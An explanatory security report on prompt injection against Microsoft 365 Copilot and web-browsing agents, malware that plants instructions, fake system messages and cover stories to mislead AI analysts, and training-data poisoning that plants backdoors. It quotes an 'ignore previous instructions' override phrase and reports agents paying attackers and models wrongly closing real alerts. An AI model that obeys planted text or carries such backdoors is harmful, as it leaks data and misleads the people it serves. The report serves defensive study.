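Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which the team published on 3 December 2026. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but they differed in how the data got out. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

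One attack used a picture address and Bing, as SearchLeak had, but required no click. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June but did not fix this flaw until November, so the June patch evidently left another route through Bing open. Another attack had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in it. Microsoft's servers sent the data out when they processed the file in the background. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), reports that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

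The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs to analyse data. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that these programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent the data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was raised from an initial 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10.

| Attack | What the victim did | How the data left | Which protection failed | Microsoft's patch |
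|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Picture address, through Teams | Injection classifier, link filter, list of approved sites | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a Microsoft link | Picture address, through Bing | Clean-up of answers, list of approved sites | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak: pictures | Asked Copilot a question | Picture address, through Bing | Injection protections | 15 November 2026 |
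| ReLeak: files | Asked Copilot a question | Link in a generated file | Injection protections | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | Asked Copilot a question | Direct connection from the sandbox | Injection protections, network isolation | 17 September 2026 |

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft took at most about seven weeks to fix the one in the code interpreter and roughly three months or more to fix the other two. Each new ability Microsoft gave Copilot, such as writing files or running code, had added a possible way for data to leak. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

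ReLeak was a demonstration by researchers who told Microsoft about it and published after the fixes. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. However, the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), published by TechRadar, calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

### Injection outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to use prompt injection, though mostly in simpler ways. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found in July. In both, the attackers pushed their websites up the search rankings and hid instructions in parts of the page that people do not see. One site posed as the documentation of a software library. Its instructions told AI agents working on a programming task that they had to buy a $3 licence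 key to fix an error, and gave them steps for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its instructions told agents to treat it as the real one.

Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites, running it with 26 language models. With four of them, the agent made the payment. Two other models judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they could not compare it with the real one. The test shows that the scam could work on some agents, but the article mentions no victims.

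In October, the email security company Barracuda described phishing messages that target both a person and that person's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the message Barracuda analysed carried a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent in an inbox summary. Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice with hidden text telling the assistant to add a false task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or measure any harm.

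Attacks that put a false line in a summary do not need all three conditions for data theft. They rely on the employee to act on the false line, so they work without access to private data or a way to send it out. A filter on outgoing links would not stop them.

The public evidence therefore shows criminals trying the technique, but no confirmed large theft. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a company that lost data this way might easily not have noticed. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the data left through Microsoft's own services.

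### Filters and training

One common defence is a filter that checks incoming text, such as the classifier that EchoLeak evaded. Another is to train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Researchers first tested both defences with fixed sets of malicious messages, which no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025.

A real attacker can rewrite a message that fails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an experiment from autumn 2025 in which attackers adapted to twelve published defences and raised their success rates from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. These attackers had a considerable advantage because, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, they knew exactly how each defence worked. *AutoDojo* used an attacker that improves its messages with only a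 few queries to a language model. Five defences had nearly eliminated fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, but this attacker regained some success against four of them.

Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues tested models on attacks carried over from a public competition, run by Gray Swan, in which people try to trick models by hand. They report that fewer than 1 per cent of these attacks now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Carried-over attacks are easier to resist than ones written for the target model, for the same reason that a patch computed against one car detector works less well on another. A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If an attacker sends a hundred differently worded emails, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success,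 there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker could also buy a Copilot subscription, test emails privately, and send the version that works to many companies.

Kurakin and colleagues tested what a stronger automated attacker could do. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated areas. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, while the attacker wants the agent to record vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker can insert text only into the result of the last booking step. The attack counts as a success only if the agent uses the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

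The attacker is a swarm of AI agents divided into teams. Each team starts with a strategy, and its members propose messages, see how the target responds and read one another's notes on a shared board. Partial scores guide the search. For example, a message that makes the target use the right tool with the wrong details scores at least 0.4 out of 1. Each team can also see the best messages from other teams, and a successful message can become an example for later searches.

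With the strongest attackers, the swarm could trick even models that had seemed robust in the public competition. Every target became less resistant as the attacker's ability increased, so a defence tested against this year's attackers may fail against next year's. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted remarkably poorly despite doing well on ordinary tests of ability, which suggests that general ability alone does not make a model resistant to injection.

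The researchers tested models rather than finished products, with the protections that Google places around Gemini turned off. They chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals because a model might refuse an action it recognises as dangerous. A model that would record false vital signs, for example, might still refuse to send out a password. The researchers point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator, but in sequence they amount to ransomware.

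### Limiting what the assistant can do

If filters and training are unreliable, designers can limit the damage when the model follows the wrong instruction. For example, a fixed rule against sending files to outside addresses still applies when an email persuades the model to send them. Progent, a defence of this kind, checks each action an agent attempts against a policy of permitted actions. It was the only defence that held in the *AutoDojo* test.

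*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports another test of Progent, with a weaker open-weight model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time in a Slack messaging task, 19 per cent in banking and never in a set of office tasks. With Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on average, and attacks written to get round it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The lower figure for the tailored attack is odd, and may mean that the attack was weak. It was a single template written by hand, whereas Kurakin's swarm could revise its messages repeatedly. The study calls the contrast with filters and training "suggestive, not conclusive".

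Progent can also update its policy during a task, using a language model that an attacker can again try to manipulate. Progent's developers measured success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent for attacks on this update step.

Other designs separate planning from reading. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model receives only the user's request and writes out the steps, while another reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An email can then supply a date or a name but cannot add a step. This is a drawback when an employee writes "do what the client asks in this email", because the steps have to come from the email. A strict version of the design has to refuse such a request or ask for confirmation.

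David C recommends a simpler rule from a discussion on X, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could not have used the company's confidential files in the same task after reading a stranger's email. But employees also couldn't ask Copilot to check a customer's complaint against the internal contract file, which is the sort of job companies buy it for. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

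A company could choose which of the three conditions to give up. Copilot would be little more than a public chatbot without private data, and it could not read outside mail, shared documents or the web without untrusted text. Blocking the routes by which data can leave would probably limit Copilot least, since most answers do not need pictures from other sites, but ReLeak shows how hard it is to find every route. The code interpreter's isolation, a fixed limit of the kind David C favours, failed because of a bug. Programmers can permanently fix such a bug, but not the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

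Limiting the assistant's tools also does little against false summaries. Barracuda recommends requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, and stripping hidden text before the assistant reads a message. Human approval works only if the person confirms the change with the supplier instead of relying on the assistant's summary. Stripping hidden text would stop many of the attacks Barracuda saw, but not visible instructions written as if for the recipient. EchoLeak's email got past the classifier this way.

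### Can the flaw be removed?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed as SQL injection was. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by correcting the code that lets an outsider misuse the program's authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and developers can only try to impose one with filters, training and labels. Companies should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, keep logs that would reveal failed attempts, and distrust any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

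The argument is convincing that models can't guarantee resistance to these attacks, but less convincing about how often the attacks will succeed. A model that predicts the next token can still learn to treat labelled emails differently from the user's request, and the falling success rates of fixed and hand-written attacks suggest that models have partly learned this. This is weaker protection than a parameterised query, which works however clever the attacker is. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm, for example, found messages that worked on models with very low failure rates in earlier tests. But they conclude that developers should keep attacking their own models automatically and training against what they find, which assumes that defenders can stay ahead of attackers for a while.

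Ravia is somewhat more hopeful about detection. A filter could check whether outside text causes the model to retrieve internal data, rather than whether an email looks malicious. Ravia considers it inherently difficult, but not impossible, to recognise an email like EchoLeak's as an injection. He writes that Aim had developed protections based on scope violations. Aim had a commercial interest in saying so, and Ravia gives no success rates for those protections against attackers who adapt.

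Designs such as CaMeL and Progent respond differently, by building limits into the system around the model so that the system isn't confused even when the model is. David C largely agrees and recommends such limits. The remaining disagreement is over how useful an assistant can be under them, and companies are settling it in practice by connecting assistants to more of their data and tools. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few of those sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

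## Malware written to mislead AI security tools

Security teams use models for three main jobs. Antivirus programs use them to classify each new file as malicious or harmless. In security operations centres, where analysts monitor a company's networks, language models sort the alerts from other tools and close those that look like false alarms. Language models also increasingly read the code of suspicious programs and write the analyst's report.

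In each job, the defender's model reads material supplied by the attacker. The author of a malicious program decides what the file contains, including text that has no effect when the program runs. Alerts include text from logs, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers control many log fields, such as web addresses and attempted usernames. An attacker targeting Copilot depended on it retrieving a particular email, but security tools routinely examine suspicious files.

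### Strings from a video game

An early case involved Cylance, whose antivirus product used a neural network to judge programs. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product turned each program into 7,000 numbers, based on properties such as its date and the text strings in it. The network combined these into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. Because Cylance shipped the model inside the product, Skylight's researchers could take it apart and score as many files as they liked in private.

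Researchers studying Cylance's antivirus product found that it had a short list of exceptions that could override its neural network's score, including one for the online game Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game, which might have led it to treat the game's strings as signs of a harmless program. To test this, they added strings from the game to the end of a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Its score rose from −852 to 999, where higher scores meant safer files, and the tool still worked because the computer never executes the added text. The same method disguised all ten entries on a list of the most common malware and 88.5 per cent of a set of 384 malicious files.

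Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 and Cylance sent customers a patch three days later, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) by the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws. In Cylance's own tests, the method worked 50 per cent of the time. The patch added checks for tampering and removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining properties "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and in September Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition.

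Other networks may be harder to fool with borrowed content. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. Adding random or harmless content to malicious files fooled it at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for ten kilobytes of content computed from the model's gradients.

### A message to the AI analyst

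In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines. The program contained a message asking any AI model that read the code to ignore its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, for *In the Wild* (2025). Both ignored the message and continued the analysis.

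The program looked unfinished because it collected files from the computer but printed their contents instead of sending them anywhere. Check Point Research could only speculate about why the author had included the message. The case matters mainly because it is the first public example of malware that tries prompt injection on an AI analyst.

Direct commands also did badly in later experiments. When Pandey and Bhujang put them in log entries, GPT-4o-mini still recognised every malicious entry. Text that gave the model a new role worked much better, hiding 68 per cent of malicious entries from a version without special protection.

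### Gaslight

The malware described in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) was more serious. It could copy a Mac user's saved passwords and browser data, and it gave its operator remote control of the computer. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, assessed with high confidence that the malware belonged to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's detection rule for the file belonged to a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean malware.

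The file contained 38 fabricated system messages, formatted to look like data that an analysis program might pass to a language model. Some were false reports that the session had expired, memory had run out or the disk was full, and others were warnings of injection attacks. They were meant to make the model stop early or refuse to continue by making it appear that its own tools were failing, whereas Skynet's message was meant to produce a false verdict.

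SentinelLABS did not identify a specific target product or report testing whether the messages worked. Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an Apple update drew the researchers' attention to it in early June. On 23 June, the VirusTotal engines that examine files without running them still did not detect it. That isn't evidence that the messages fooled a language model, since such engines can miss new malware for many other reasons. Apple's detection rule matched only the file's exact hash, so changing a single byte would have evaded it.

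States may have an incentive to compromise rivals' defensive models early, but Gaslight's messages required no prior access to any model. SentinelLABS recommends keeping hostile content away from the model entirely, which is difficult when the model has to examine that content as evidence. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites experiments in which a filter caught all 20 injected messages in lists of a program's strings, but only 15 of 24 in code reconstructed from the program. Attackers who adapted their messages got past the filter in 13 of 20 cases.

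### Making the model refuse

Other attackers tried to stop the analysis by triggering the model's safety guardrails. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file opened with text about classified weapons documents, followed by the malicious code.

Cohen gave the file to several models, and the trick often worked on them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked the response when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal.

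A refusal hides the malware only if the scanner treats the refusal as a clean result. If the scanner sends every refused file to a person, the refusal would instead draw attention to the attack. An attacker could still waste analysts' time by sending many files that make the model refuse.

The technique spread quickly. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports similar text in some files from the Hades campaign, which involved an estimated 143 software packages. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script with such text in a comment. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and notes that public reports don't name any product the script got past. By October 2026 such methods were common enough that Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions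 and read this blog* (2026) surveyed them under the name "AI-analysis evasion".

### Cover stories

Attackers can also leave the suspicious code in plain view and supply an innocent explanation for it. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took malicious Windows programs and added text claiming that they were part of a genuine security product. The claim was plausible because security products do some of the same things as spyware, such as monitoring what happens on a computer.

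Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, identified 35 of the original programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it judged 30 of them harmless. Direct commands changed none of its verdicts to harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, but neither model called any program harmless. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the 35 by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated nine of its 25 as only suspicious in their original form.

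The story worked less well on Linux malware, much of which was built to take over small internet-connected devices and looked less like a security product. Gemini classified 16 of 40 such programs as harmless.

Warning the model helped but did not solve the problem. When the researchers told Gemini that the attacker controlled text in the file and that it should verify any claims, the number of Windows programs it judged harmless fell from 29 to 15. They recommend having ordinary software check the claims first, for example by testing whether the file carries a valid digital signature from the company it names, and then giving the model both the claim and the result.

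### One malware family among a million files

Suppose an automated tool checks a million files a day, sends 10,000 for closer examination and clears the rest. A thousand of the files belong to one malware family. With a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the tool wrongly clears one of these a day. If the attacker finds a disguise that raises the miss rate to 5 per cent, the tool wrongly clears 50 a day.

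The operators would probably not notice this in their totals. The number of flagged files falls from 10,000 to 9,951, but it would typically vary by about 100 by chance. Detections of this family fall from 999 to 950, but that could just as well be because the attacker sent fewer files. Testing the tool on old samples would not reveal the problem either, because they lack the disguise.

Analysts could check a random 1,000 of the cleared files each day. At five minutes per file, this would take 83 hours of work a day, and they would find a missed file only about once every 20 days, by which time about 1,000 malicious files would have got through.

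A second detector that watches what programs do when they run could reveal the problem on the first day. If it catches 90 per cent of the files that the first tool misses, only five get through, and alerts about files that the first tool had cleared rise from about one a day to 45. Without a second detector, the first people to notice might be the victims or outside researchers. Skylight, for example, found the flaw in Cylance because it went looking for it.

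### Layers of detection and automated review

The usual reply to attacks on security models is that an attacker who fools one model still has to get past other detectors and human analysts. Both Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center recommended combining machine learning with older methods. The Shai-Hulud sample shows why this can work. Cohen points out that the package ran code during installation although it supposedly contained only type definitions, a mismatch that a simple rule could detect regardless of a language model's output.

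Layered defenses help less if one change defeats several layers. Choi and colleagues' modified files also got past Windows Defender in 10 of the 39 cases where it had detected the original. The added content changed file properties that Defender uses for detection, even though Defender did not interpret the cover story.

Human review is limited instead by the number of alerts people can read. Canale simulated a large company's network and measured how many attacks a team would find if it could tolerate ten false alarms a day. When the network grew tenfold, the share of attacks found by one of the better detection systems fell from 62 per cent to 32 per cent. Companies therefore have good reason to let a model close some alerts.

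In the simulation, language models removed about 90 per cent of false alarms. But they also removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, even though nobody had tried to deceive them. An attacker who added cover stories, saw the verdicts and tried again got a small Gemini model to close 56 per cent of the cases that it had not already closed by itself, within eight attempts. The larger Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent after one attempt and the same share after four. Real attackers would rarely see the verdict on an alert, so they would find it harder to improve their stories this way.

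Automated review could also undo the benefit of the second detector in the example above. If a language model wrongly closed a third of the 45 alerts through unrelated errors, analysts would still see 30 and could work out what had happened. But if all 45 files carried the same cover story and it misled the model, analysts might see none, and the closed alerts would look like a reduction in false alarms.

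Training a model to review alerts can make it too willing to close them. Canale gave a small model one point for closing a false alarm and took one away for closing an attack. The model got half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. With these scores, closing an alert earned more points on average than sending it to a person whenever the probability of an attack was below 40 per cent. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent across six training runs. Canale suspects that the scoring was responsible but could not test this directly.

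One way to reduce the risk is to require more evidence before closing an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent propose a decision, another challenge it and a third judge between them, and they set stricter requirements for dismissing an alert. They report that this kind of structure can substantially improve results. However, all three agents may read the same text from the attacker, which could mislead all of them.

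Canale instead used fixed rules to limit what the model could decide. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported high confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 went to analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In a second set of simulations, it closed four of 23. The rules help only with attacks that an earlier stage has detected, and that stage found just 17 per cent of attacks of the types Canale had left out when tuning the system.

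## Planting hidden behaviour through training data: the 250-document experiment

An attacker can also write text for a model to learn from, long before anyone uses the model. This is called data poisoning, and researchers have mostly studied it as a way to plant a backdoor. An experiment published in October 2025 found that the attack did not become harder as models grew, at least for a simple backdoor. Researchers had assumed that it would, because larger models learn from more text.

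### How a model learns a trigger

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training documents. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters, always followed by nonsense, training on each one strengthens the model's association between the two. The other documents don't contain the string, so training on them does little to weaken that association, and the model still learns to write normally when the string is absent.

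Attackers can also poison *fine-tuning*, a later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They can confine the behaviour to the trigger by using pairs of examples that differ only in whether the trigger is present. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models this way in *ToxScreen*. For example, they trained a model to answer harmful requests containing the token "pls" and to refuse the same requests without it.

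Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a tester will not find it by chance. Average scores on general tests are also of little help. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models had average scores within about 2.5 per cent of those of clean versions.

### The October 2025 experiment

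Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

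Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They chose gibberish mainly because it is easy to measure without further training, though someone could also use such a backdoor to make assistants useless on websites that contain the trigger.

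The measure was *perplexity*. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 100 means the text is about as unpredictable as if each token were drawn from 100 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

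With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked at every size. Anthropic's published curves show that by the end of training the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes, and the curves are hard to tell apart.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance is the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. In the two largest models, perplexity began to climb steeply after the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. In the smallest model, the climb came after roughly 150 to 250, and halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference.

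Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data in which 0.1 to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches. The researchers suspect that a model must make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, and that all the examples in one batch contribute to a single adjustment.

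The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Raising the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, behaved much the same way.

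### Why a constant number matters

The poisoned documents in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier experiments had instead fixed the attacker's share of the training data, for example at 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

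| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent of the training data would be about nine million documents. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, which the experiment did not test, the attack would get easier, because a larger training set takes in more of the web and gives the attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

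This reasoning applies to backdoors, not to attempts to make a model worse at everything. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, approximately as a power law. Clean text competes directly with that kind of poison, but it contains almost nothing that bears on a rare trigger. The activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* hope to make chatbots useless, so the amount of poisoned text they need grows with the training set.

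### Getting the documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting access to the data had always been the attacker's main difficulty, and that the exact number of documents mattered less. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to get that access for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites, as propagandists do.

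The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters of one public training set. At these rates, about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the training data, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so an attacker who picked only crawled pages with one would need about 6,300 by the same figures, if every site accepted the comment. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, and companies' private filters may be stricter or looser than the public one.

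### Harmful behaviour and later training

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex or harmful behaviour needs more documents. They also left open whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

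Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both points with a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work on the command line, training them first on worked examples, then on comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally on practice tasks with automatic marking.

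The backdoor survived, and the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests that mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The smaller models did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. None of the models ran the command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks, and the poisoned version of the largest model scored 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean version. An attacker would not have to deliver this trigger, because it would occur naturally on the targeted company's computers. A different trigger, a rare string of symbols planted in text the agent read, worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests.

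Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries is a lenient standard, since an independent 8 per cent chance on each try would be enough to reach 92.7 per cent. But an agent in daily use may well encounter the trigger that many times.

The wording of the poison greatly affected the result. Imitation conversations, in which a user gives the trigger and an assistant replies with the command, reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model. The 92.7 per cent came from ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habitual reply more easily than it corrects a false belief. The technical documents are also harder to filter because they have no conversation format to search for.

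This experiment doesn't extend the 250-document result to harmful behaviour. A share of 0.1 per cent was about half a million documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. With 50,000 the figure was 0.8 per cent, so both results are probably mostly noise around a small effect. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the more effective file-path trigger at these lower doses. All three models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were easier to poison, but not whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

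Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they poisoned training data to make models favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, models of all sizes shifted towards the favoured brand by about 19 to 21 percentage points before fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. A mild preference that shows up in every conversation may be easier to train away than a command tied to a rare trigger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

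Both used smaller models than the 2025 study. Hughes and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only fine-tuned them. Their best backdoors made the largest model label harmful requests as safe 96 per cent of the time and stop refusing 40 per cent of the time, but one meant to turn its tone negative worked only 8 per cent of the time. Companies that fine-tune coding agents on outside data face a similar risk. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, like tampered model files, can lead such agents to run malicious code.

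### False medical advice

Poisoned training data can be dangerous even without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by adding false medical articles written by AI. According to NYU Langone, corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data was enough to increase the risk of medical harm significantly. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent.

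Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models. The false claims covered selected topics, and a model can give bad advice on a few of them without lowering its overall score. The team's examples included a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could put such a text on a web page, hidden from readers, in time for a known visit by the software that collects training data.

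The 0.001 per cent is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. But a hospital cannot tell from a percentage alone whether an attack on a much larger model would need more articles.

The researchers' defence checks medical claims in the model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, but the review's figures imply that nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. A hospital could use it without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the model, but only for claims that the database covers.

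### Finding a backdoor

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their poisoned documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. This advantage belongs mainly to the developer, since a hospital that downloads a model has the weights but not the training data, and a customer who uses one over the internet has neither.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs access to the model's weights. It relies on three signs of a backdoor. A backdoored model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Given only the special markers that normally open a conversation, it tends to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search much easier than trying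 the 10¹⁵ combinations mentioned above. The scanner collects the leaked fragments and scores pieces of them as possible triggers.

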